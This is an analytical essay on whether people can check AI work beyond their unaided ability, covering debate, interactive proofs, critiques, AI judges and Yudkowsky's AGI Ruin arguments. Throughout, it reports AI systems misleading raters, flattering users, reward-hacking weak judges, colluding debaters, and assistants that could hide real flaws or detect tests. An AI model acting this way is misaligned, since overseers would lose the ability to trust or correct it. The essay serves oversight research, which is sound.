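Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the experiment on passages. The software had cut each passage off so early that in about 87% of cases the model lacked the information to answer. The reward model was not given any of the passage, so it could only reward answers for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general chatbot ratings, using a newer model and complete passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed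 near 50% in the original experiment. They also found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not repeat the human part or the other two versions.

People approved more wrong answers after the original training, so a model that cannot find the right answer can still learn to give convincing wrong ones. But the experiment is poor evidence that this happens when the model can find the right answer and the reward model has what it needs to recognise it. When humans cannot evaluate an output, the people rating it cannot recognise the right answer either, so the result is more relevant to these outputs than to ordinary ones.

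Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the training that kept flattery in check. Users noticed within days, so most could recognise the fault even though their ratings had encouraged it.

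### Mistakes in the answer key

Fatigue and flattery can sway human judges but not tests or answer keys, though the people who write these make mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI released it in 2024 after developers had screened the problems for unfair tests, including tests that reject correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, chosen because AI models often failed them, and reported that at least 59.4% of those (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

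Mistakes in an answer key matter more as AI systems improve. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers in a key are wrong, and a system loses a mark whenever it disagrees with the key. A system that answers half of the questions correctly loses about 550 marks, 50 of them for right answers. A system that answers 95% correctly loses about 145 marks, 95 of them for right answers. An examiner who trusts the key would think the better system still had a lot to learn, even though about two thirds of its apparent mistakes are errors in the key.

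OpenAI and Epoch found these errors by examining the problems again, so humans were able to detect them. But experts had written or reviewed both sets of problems from the start, which suggests that one round of expert checking is often not enough.

### Flaws that someone has hidden

Wentworth argues that when the producer is adversarial, the checker has to be sure that nothing is wrong anywhere. Christiano agrees that proving arbitrary software secure is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw in a program that the defender has to check in full. But he expects AI systems to point out flaws, which people could then confirm.

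One commenter suggested that both could be right because they are talking about different claims. "This program is safe" is a claim about every possible input, while "this input breaks the program" is a claim about one. The first is easier to refute than to confirm, like the claim that a traveling salesman's route is the shortest.

Another commenter asked how pointing out flaws could ever justify trusting a program. An AI system reports a problem, programmers fix it, and the system reports another. When the reports stop, the programmers still do not know whether the program is safe or the system has missed a problem.

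Christiano asked for an example of a software vulnerability that people find hard to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth instead brought up juries, which he considers notoriously unreliable even though each side's lawyer points out the faults in the other's case. Someone objected that jurors may misunderstand or ignore their instructions, in which case their mistakes would be weak evidence of whether people can follow a good argument. Neither Wentworth nor Christiano gave a software example. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can hide a flaw in it that no efficient test will find.

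How much protection an imperfect check gives depends on how many flaws the producer needs. If a checker has a chance $p$ of catching each flaw, and catches or misses each one independently, then with $m$ flaws

$$\text{chance of catching at least one} = 1 - (1-p)^m$$

With $p$ = 5%, a producer who hides 60 flaws gets caught about 95% of the time, but one who hides a single flaw gets caught only 5% of the time. This supports Christiano's view in cases like embezzlement, where the thief has to falsify the accounts every week, and Wentworth's in cases where one surviving flaw is enough to do the damage.

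### Outputs that change the judge

Reading an output can change the reader's mind about whether it is good. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated.

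| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for two coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved so little that the improvement may have been due to chance.

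The AI systems' advantage came largely from speed. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to short replies at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

People should change their minds when they learn relevant facts, so persuading someone doesn't necessarily mean misleading them. But the listeners were very bad at telling which claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned a lot from false claims, as much as from true ones.

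Persuasion affected what people did as well as what they said. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and their effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about public opinion, but less so about a reviewer who has to decide the same day whether to approve something.

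The listeners were paid survey participants whose job was not to check anything, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about professional reviewers. The experiments also showed nothing as extreme as what Yudkowsky fears. He applies the air conditioner example to the human mind, which people understand poorly and which is subject to illusions, hypnosis and psychosis. He expects a superintelligence could use such effects to defeat people in ways they would not understand even if they saw its strategy. If he is right, giving reviewers more time with an output could make their judgement worse.

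A reviewer who approves a plan after a long conversation with the AI system that wrote it may not know whether the plan's merits or the conversation convinced them. A second reviewer who sees only the plan is not influenced by the conversation, though the plan itself may be written to persuade. Judging by the experiment with short, slow replies, limiting how much the system can write also helps, but it would give reviewers less of the information they need to judge the plan.

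## How far assistance extends human checking

Anyone with a proof assistant can check the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, though nobody could do so by reading them. "Beyond human evaluation" may mean beyond people working unaided, or beyond people with every available aid, including other AI systems. Writers seldom say which they mean. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe tasks that "exceed human evaluative capacity" and then test whether AI systems can help people judge unfamiliar questions, so they must mean people working unaided. The argument that people would have to trust a powerful AI system blindly depends on the second meaning, because people who can judge the output with help don't have to trust it blindly.

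Researchers call the search for such help scalable oversight. The overseer may be a person or a weaker AI system.

### Questioning an untrusted prover

Complexity theorists have worked out how much a weak checker can learn by questioning a powerful party that may be lying. They call the checker the verifier, the other party the prover, and the exchange an interactive proof.

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He shows her the balls, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. She can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing correctly in all of 20 rounds is about one in a million. The man can therefore check his friend's claim without trusting her or seeing the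 difference himself, as long as she does not know how the coin landed.

A similar method can check how many combinations of true-or-false choices satisfy a formula, even when the answer has no short certificate. Suppose the prover claims that four combinations satisfy the formula "*a* or *b*". The verifier writes 1 for true and 0 for false and replaces the formula with $a + b - ab$, which equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding the values for $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ gives $a + 1$, which is 1 when $a = 0$ and 2 when $a = 1$, so the true count is 3, not 4.

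With a long formula, the verifier could not work out $a + 1$ and would ask the prover for it. To defend a count of 4, the prover has to give a different straight line, such as $2a + 1$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. The verifier then sets $a$ to a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 7. The prover now has to defend a total of 15, when the true total is 8. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so at least 100 of the 101 choices would have left the prover defending a false total.

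The verifier repeats this for each remaining statement and ends with a formula full of ordinary numbers, which it can calculate without help. For 300 statements this takes 300 rounds, which is far quicker than trying every combination. (Longer formulas give curves instead of straight lines, so the verifier has to pick from a larger range of numbers.)

In 1990 Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that a polynomial-time verifier can settle by questioning an all-powerful prover. PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and theorists believe that it includes much more. Its questions include whether a route through a set of cities is the shortest possible and who can force a win in many board games. Questioning a prover can therefore settle claims that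 probably have no short written proof. But the method requires an exactly defined question and a prover that can work out the answer, and for the hardest questions in PSPACE that would take any known computer an astronomically long time.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces the verifier with a person who makes mistakes. In its example, a conference organiser tests a language model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts by checking randomly chosen requirements against her records. If the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, each check has a one in 20 chance of exposing the conflict, and she would have to check 19 requirements to have a 95% chance of finding it. Random questions work much better in the counting example because nearly every question would expose a false count.

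Zhang and colleagues prove that a person can keep the chance of accepting a false claim below any chosen level, whatever the model answers. To use this result, she needs to know how often a check could pass a false claim and how often she makes mistakes. Her mistakes can also lead her to reject a true claim. If she carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and rejects a schedule if any check fails, a perfect schedule has only a 55% chance of passing 30 checks.

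### Debate between two AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a debate in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Each system would choose what to question in the other's argument, and developers would train both to win.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for one input. The writer traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, which uses a library (a collection of ready-made code), and the writer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can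 settle the argument in a minute by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the program.

Debate can save a judge a lot of work. If two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, they can compare their values halfway through to find which half they disagree about, then divide that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, the judge has to check only the one remaining step.

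With perfect debaters, a polynomial-time judge could in principle settle any question in PSPACE. Debate can also use human judgement where no formula exists, for example when the last disputed step is whether a sentence is rude. But the dispute has to end in something the judge can settle. A debate about a hundred-year national plan might come down to how people in 2090 will vote, which the judge cannot settle.

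### Flaws that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that the opponent knows it is wrong but cannot find the mistake. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

Suppose Alice, in a debate with Bob before a judge, says that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of her ten claims is false, but Bob cannot tell which without factoring the number. He has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, and Alice can then divide the range he picks into ten more. The judge could run the same test here, but in other debates Bob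 may have good reasons for doubt that the judge cannot check.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that Bob estimate the probability that each claim is true, and how the claims depend on each other, instead of finding the false claim. Alice must then pick an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example, Bob gives each range a 90% chance of being free of factors and says that exactly one of the claims is false. His estimates imply that the number is not prime. Alice does not know which claim is false either, so she cannot reliably identify a bad estimate and gets almost no reward.

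They prove that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average without using much more computing power than she does. For an honest Alice to win, she has to know the answer to every claim she makes, and her argument has to be stable. If each part has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, stability means that

$$\text{probability that the conclusion is wrong} \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

for some small number $\rho$. Say that 600 of 900 studies find that a drug works. At least 150 of those 600 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so the probability of this is at most $4\epsilon$, and $\rho$ is 4. If a conclusion depends on 900 steps and every one of them is necessary, the probability can be as high as $900\epsilon$.

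This kind of debate takes less work than checking the whole argument only if $\rho$ is much smaller than the number of parts. It therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence better than those that rest on a long chain of reasoning. An honest Alice can lose with a true but unstable argument, which is safer than accepting a false one but makes the method less useful. The guarantee also assumes that the person's final judgement is correct. Three of the authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

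### Reporting a flaw

A simpler kind of help is a critique, in which an AI system points out a possible flaw and a person checks it. Leike gives the example of a reported bug in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Confirming a bug is easier than finding it because the report can identify the faulty line and an input that triggers the fault. Some bugs require a complicated test to demonstrate, which the programmer may need another assistant to check.

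Leike suggests building up assistance in levels. People would train an assistant on tasks they can judge unaided, use it to judge harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and so on. He admits that this quickly leads to assistants whose own work people cannot judge directly.

People also need to know how much to trust an assistant when it reports no flaws. Leike proposes planting subtle flaws in real answers, giving reviewers either the original or the flawed version at random, and comparing how many flaws they find with and without help. In an experiment on summaries, people found more flaws when they had model-written critiques, though Leike called the effect subtle. Planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones an AI system makes, so this test can make an assistant look more useful than it is.

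### Experiments with human judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. But the debaters could quote the story, so the judges may have gained mostly from seeing evidence. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help when judges had the same information as the debaters.

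Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer produced no improvement. When groups of judges took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs, but the judges remained far from reliable, since guessing would be right half the time.

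A debater can also win votes through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote AI debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or an early framing of the evidence designed to stick in the judge's mind. Among 369 judges, these changes moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The average trick might have a smaller effect, because they kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, but an adversarial debater would also choose tricks that work.

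Debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that arguing for the truth helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones. When listeners were unsure of the answer, AI systems were equally persuasive with true and false claims. These conversations had no opposing debater, so they show what one would have to overcome.

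### AI systems that check AI systems

People cannot read every output, so developers increasingly use AI systems to check them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems from 12 standard test sets in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged the others' solutions without seeing the correct answers. The checkers usually recognised correct solutions, but they missed far more of the errors made by stronger models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

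Zhou and colleagues compared weak and strong models' errors on the same problems, so harder problems do not explain the difference. Weak models often contradicted themselves. Strong models made a mistake early and then reasoned consistently from it, which made the solution look right.

The stronger model can still give better results because it makes fewer errors. Suppose the weak model is right half the time and the strong one 90% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of correct solutions from either. With Qwen2.5-72B's error rates, checking raises the share of correct solutions from 50% to 74% for the weak model, but only from 90% to 91% for the strong one. A better checker does not always help. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was little better than a much smaller model at judging solutions from strong models.

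In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether an AI judge evaluates solutions better when a critic comments on them. They used programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. With a critic, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, and did no better in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its criticisms. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

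Other results vary by judge too. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may have been due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that its weakest judge did 6.3% better on average when two models worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, but stronger judges did slightly worse. Cooperation also protects the judge less than debate does, because the two models may agree on a wrong answer.

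Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system grows, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They measured ability in Elo points, the chess rating scale on which a player 400 points ahead should win about 10 games out of 11. Models played four games, either as overseers or as opponents trying to defeat oversight. From the results, they estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed against an AI system rated 400 points above the first overseer.

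| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. Success rates fell further as the gaps grew. These figures are extrapolations from simple games, and many of the faults hidden in the code game were obvious to people.

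### Training against an AI checker

A checker's error rate can change once developers train a model to satisfy it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded answers that an AI judge accepted. With one small judge, the share of accepted answers rose from 62% to 100%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 2%. With a larger judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Even the larger judge accepted a neat solution that incorrectly added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where a model earns more reward without doing the task any better.

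A critic can reduce reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When they rewarded the model only for convincing the judge, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as training continued. When they also trained it to criticise its own solutions in a separate role, accuracy reached 74.7% and held up for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Developers without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, so avoiding the later fall helps them more than the two extra points.

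The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit could also stop a critic from explaining a complicated flaw.

### Whether people have to trust the assistant

One objection is that people who cannot check an AI system's work cannot check an assistant's evaluation of it either. This is true when the assistant gives only a verdict. If it says that a program is safe and people have no other evidence, they have to trust the assistant.

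People do not have to trust an assistant that reports a flaw they can confirm for themselves. A dishonest assistant can waste their time with false reports or keep quiet about a real flaw, but it cannot make a correct program fail a test. So people can safely use an untrusted assistant to reject bad outputs, but they need more evidence than its silence before accepting an output.

Interactive proofs can supply evidence that an answer is correct, since their guarantee holds even if the prover is dishonest. People need an exact question, a prover capable of answering it, and a reliable way to run the checks. They also have to keep each random choice secret until the prover has committed to an answer. A proof assistant also removes the need to trust the prover when somebody can state the claim formally.

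People can use debate without trusting either debater, as long as the debaters oppose each other. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. This is a particular worry when both debaters are copies of the same model, as they often are in experiments. Training each debater to win rewards it for exposing the other. Kenton and colleagues found that this incentive could overcome instructions to behave badly, though a model with harmful goals of its own might be harder to correct than one following instructions.

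People can measure how often an assistant misses flaws by planting some, provided that the assistant cannot tell planted flaws from real ones. A dishonest assistant that could tell them apart would report every planted flaw and hide the real ones. Leike has a similar worry, that an AI system could learn to recognise tasks its overseers cannot judge and act without constraint on those.

Building up assistance in levels requires trust in each assistant, because people use it to judge the next one. Each step can be easier than supervising the strongest system directly, but the chain fails if any step fails. If each of five steps had a 90% chance of working and they failed independently, the chain would work about 59% of the time.

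## The argument from usefulness to danger, premise by premise

Debate, interactive proofs and planted flaws are ways to get useful work from an AI system that people do not trust. Yudkowsky thinks no method of checking outputs can make such a system safe to use for a pivotal act, because people could not check the plan it gave them.

The essay for MIRI in which he says so is a version of "AGI Ruin" (2022), his list of 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, will kill everyone by default. Points 28 to 30 deal with checking. They amount to this argument:

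1. A pivotal act that people cannot already carry out needs a plan that people could not have made.
2. If people could not have made a plan, they cannot check it.
3. It is dangerous to act on an unchecked plan from an AI system that nobody has good reason to trust.
4. So an AI system useful enough for a pivotal act is dangerous, unless people have good reason to trust it.

Yudkowsky does not state premise 2 explicitly, but he needs it, or another premise that serves the same purpose, to conclude that a plan people could not have made is dangerous to use.

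### Why people could not have made the plan

Yudkowsky defends premise 1 by pointing out that nobody has performed a pivotal act yet. In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, he said that if such an act did not require a superintelligence, people could do it now. He therefore expects the AI system to contribute knowledge that people lack.

People can also be unable to do something because there is too much of it. Programmers know how to find and fix security flaws, but there are too few of them to check all the software that runs hospitals and power stations. An AI system that found and fixed the flaws in all of it would produce something humans could not, without knowing anything new about the world.

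*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer lc, uses this kind of work as a counterexample to point 30. According to lc, current AI systems are much better at security research than lc is, and can quickly read an application's whole source code and test dozens of unusual cases. Yet lc says that lc would understand almost everything they do if they explained it along the way.

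This is good evidence that people can understand work they could not have done in the time available. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, whose usual example of a pivotal act is a swarm of tiny machines that destroys every GPU. Nobody knows how to build those machines, however many engineers they hire. If a pivotal act required only a large amount of familiar work, people could at least check samples of it. But we can infer little from lc's experience with software about an act that depends on unfamiliar science.

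### From "could not make" to "cannot check"

Point 30 begins with an AI system that discovers things people do not know, so that it can make "plans we wouldn't be able to make ourselves". Yudkowsky says the system knows, at the least, that a certain series of actions leads to the world people want. He argues that people will then be unable to work out "all the results" of those actions, and he concludes that no pivotal output is "humanly checkable".

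People who could not have made a plan may still be able to know its results, because the AI system can pass on what it found. A safe with a six-digit combination has a million possibilities, but someone who is given the right one can check it in one try. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a real example. No one could have written its 17 million lines unaided in the time it took Claude and Alpöge, but several independent programs checked them within a day. So premise 2 is false as a claim about outputs in general.

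The argument also moves too quickly from humans being unable to work out "all the results" of a plan to the plan not being "humanly checkable". Nobody can work out all the results of opening a bakery, where a customer might meet her future husband or choke on a cherry stone. People still open bakeries because they can be confident enough that nothing terrible will happen on a large scale. Checking a plan means finding out whether it is good enough to use, which requires predicting far less than all its results.

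Someone can accept that an AI system considers options people would never think of and still believe that people could check the option it chooses. Some of Google DeepMind's alignment researchers may hold both views. In 2022, eight of them gave their opinions of Yudkowsky's list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Point 28, which says that a powerful AI system searches options that people do not, was among those they agreed with most. Point 30, which is about whether people can check such a system's output, was among those that divided them most.

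The comparison with proofs also fails when testing a wrong answer can do harm. If a wrong combination to the safe sets off a bomb, trying a combination is not a sensible way to check it. A proof assistant can reject a million bad proofs without hurting anyone, but people who test a plan by carrying it out may get only one try.

Yudkowsky further argues for point 30 that if you can foresee every effect of an AI system's actions, the system must be much weaker than people in that field, since you could not foresee every effect of what a hostile person of your own intelligence might do. This sets the same excessive standard as "all the results". It also undermines the link between usefulness and danger. If a person no cleverer than you can hide a trap in a plan, you may be unable to check plans that you could have made yourself. For example, a customer who knows how to weld still cannot see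 a bad weld that a builder has hidden behind plaster. The danger then comes from the producer's wish to deceive, and superhuman ability merely increases that danger.

### Plans with effects that nobody can trace

Yudkowsky can avoid the false premise by limiting premise 2 to plans for the real world. He says in point 29 that an AI system's outputs pass through a huge and only partly understood domain before they have their real consequences. Premise 2 would then be that a pivotal plan works through parts of the world that people understand too poorly to rule out a disaster, and that people cannot safely test the plan first. Machine-checked proofs do not refute this version, because a theorem's truth does not depend on what happens when someone acts on it.

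Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gives the example of an AI system that provides a very long string of instructions for making DNA. Reviewers decode it and find that the DNA supposedly codes for a protein factory, which can build another factory, which can build tiny machines. They might confirm some of this, but it would be much harder to confirm that the instructions do everything the system claims and nothing else.

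Soares adds that a real plan resembles a tree more than a story. The AI system might propose to build a laboratory, run experiments and decide what to do next from the results. If it runs ten experiments with three possible results each, the plan has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ branches, and reviewers cannot read them all. They could instead pause the system after each experiment and check only the next step, which would take ten reviews. This would be slower, and the reviewers would still have to recognise a dangerous step, but the number of branches alone is not a reason to give up on checking.

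How much danger comes from untraceable effects depends heavily on who chose the plan. Suppose that one in a million of the plans that pass review would cause a disaster. If the planner submits one of these at random, the chance of disaster is one in a million. A hostile planner that can recognise disasters better than the reviewers will look for one. If it examines $N$ plans that would pass, the chance that it finds at least one disastrous plan is

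$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N$$

This is 63% for a million plans and over 99.99% for ten million, even though the reviewers are equally good in both cases. The reviewers would therefore learn very little about a hostile planner from a record of safe plans by honest ones.

Ngo doubted that a very capable AI system must be hostile or even have goals of its own. He suggested in 2021 that systems trained mainly to understand the world and answer questions might lack much of what people use to pursue goals. If so, their plans could contain mistakes but not deliberate traps. Yudkowsky replied that the ability to understand the world is hard to separate from the ability to pursue goals, just as nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones.

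lc thinks this "just turned out to be wrong" in the way that matters, because AI companies spend billions of dollars training models for particular tasks, and the models improve at those tasks much faster than at others. A commenter answered that companies can push one skill only a little ahead of the rest, and that each new generation of models has improved at all of them. Both could be right, because lc compares skills within a generation and the commenter compares generations. Neither observation shows whether a system that can plan a pivotal act would have goals of its own.

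Some people think that a plan can be dangerous even if the planner wants nothing. A program that only searches for plans that work will not avoid killing people unless someone specifies that it should, and specifying everything a plan must not do is hard. Yudkowsky similarly argues that something a rocket's designers overlooked is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it use less fuel. The figure of one in a million may therefore be far too low for plans powerful enough to change the world, even when they come from an honest planner.

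A commenter on lc's essay defends point 30 by saying that people could in principle understand a design for GPU-destroying machines, but might need months or years to make sure that the machines would attack only GPUs and leave people and the AI system's off-switch alone. This claim is weaker than saying that people could never check the design, and easier to believe.

It also makes the argument depend on politics. Yudkowsky told Ngo that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few organisations had AGI and could stop others from destroying the world with it. A three-year review would finish too late on that schedule. But lc thinks governments could hold back AI development for more than two years if they were serious about it. That would give people time to check some plans they otherwise couldn't.

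For this repair to work, Yudkowsky has to show that reviewers could not rule out disaster in the time available, even with small trials, simulations or reversible steps. That is plausible for machines that copy themselves in the open air, because nobody can safely test them by releasing a few. It is much less plausible for a law that restricts chip sales. Such a law would also have unforeseen effects, but governments have long experience with export controls and could repeal it.

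The conclusion has an exception because people might also find reasons to trust the planner without being able to check the plan. One of the DeepMind researchers mostly agreed with point 29 but thought people might be able to judge an AI system's reasoning when they could not judge the consequences directly. Soares considers this possible reason for trust and a second one, a long record of good behaviour on similar tasks. He is pessimistic about both, though somewhat less so about understanding the system's reasoning. He does not think a record would help much, because no one has found a safe task that resembles a pivotal act closely enough, and a clever system could tell when it was only being tested.

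### Checkable outputs that are not enough

Yudkowsky can also concede that people can check some superhuman outputs but argue that none of these would be enough. He comes close to making this concession in an unfinished dialogue about AI systems that only answer questions, which he calls oracles.

A character called Alice proposes putting an oracle in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link to Earth. Bob objects that it might find a way to manipulate whoever reads its answers. Alice adds that the oracle will run inside three layers of simulation, nobody will tell it about humans, and its answers will be only a few bits long. She would ask it which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob says that people could not trust even this answer, because a hostile oracle could use it to steer the future towards a hostile AI.

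Alice then suggests that the oracle write formal proofs of theorems people have chosen in advance. The proofs would start from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation for modern mathematics. A verifier would check each proof and output a 1 if it was valid and a 0 otherwise. Thermite would then destroy the verifier, so nobody would ever see the proof. Bob agrees that this "might actually work" but complains that it is now useless.

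Alice suggests asking the oracle whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She replies that the oracle could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob says some fields might gain decades, but his own field, AI alignment, would gain perhaps a week or a month, because most of the work there is thinking of the right theorems. If Alice let the oracle suggest theorems, it could influence how people build AI, and he would no longer consider it safe.

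Bob was right about the Riemann hypothesis. An AI system helped to prove it in November 2026, and the danger from unsafe AI did not go away. But one famous theorem is a small sample of what people might ask. Bob's estimate for alignment research also reflects how his colleagues happened to work, which could change if they had a machine that could prove any provable theorem.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument in his discussion with Ngo. He imagined aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory. He said this would offer a plausible but uncertain way to save the world, because people could try to build a system that found the proof using a huge store of shallow patterns and a very deep search, but understood mathematics less deeply than people do. He said that if anyone told him of a pivotal act that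 consisted only of proving a theorem, he would drop everything else to work on it.

So Yudkowsky believes that people can check some outputs they could not have made, but that these are not the outputs they need. He said the same about a system that only analyses data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran. Such a system would be safer than one that plans its own experiments, but he could think of no pivotal act that used it.

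Yudkowsky's evidence for this is that people have looked for a weak but pivotal act and found none. He also sees no reason why one should exist. An act that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI needs a lot of power, and if it were easy, people could do it without AI. The failed search is reasonable evidence against an obvious example, but weaker evidence against examples nobody has thought of, especially since Yudkowsky expects AI to find plans that people would miss.

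For this repair to succeed, Bob has to show that no output is both checkable and pivotal. He also has to show that people could not achieve the same thing with many checkable outputs, none of them pivotal. He gives no argument for this. When Alice brings up general progress in mathematics, he dismisses it as adding one more thing to a big pool.

### Asking only mathematical questions

A proposal written in response to "AGI Ruin" is meant to get more use out of a machine like Alice's. It involves sealing off the AI system, asking it only questions with an exact mathematical meaning, and releasing only the result from a program that checks its answers. In the more ambitious version, this program is the verifier in an interactive proof.

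People would want designs as well as yes-or-no answers. If thousands of designs met a specification, a hostile system could pick a harmful one. The author would leave it no choice by requesting the shortest design that meets the specification, or the first alphabetically if several are equally short.

People could extract this design one bit at a time. They would first find its length by asking whether any valid design has fewer than 1,000 bits, then fewer than 500, and so on. Next they would ask whether a valid design of that length begins with 0. They would write down 0 if the verified answer was yes and 1 if it was no, then ask about the next bit. A design of 1,000 bits would take roughly 1,000 questions. The system can prove a yes by giving the verifier a design, while a no may take an interactive proof.

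This removes much of a hostile planner's advantage in the calculation above, because the planner can no longer search through acceptable designs for a disastrous one. The shortest design could still be dangerous by accident. A specification covers only what its writers thought to include, and nobody knows how to write "harmless to people" as a mathematical formula.

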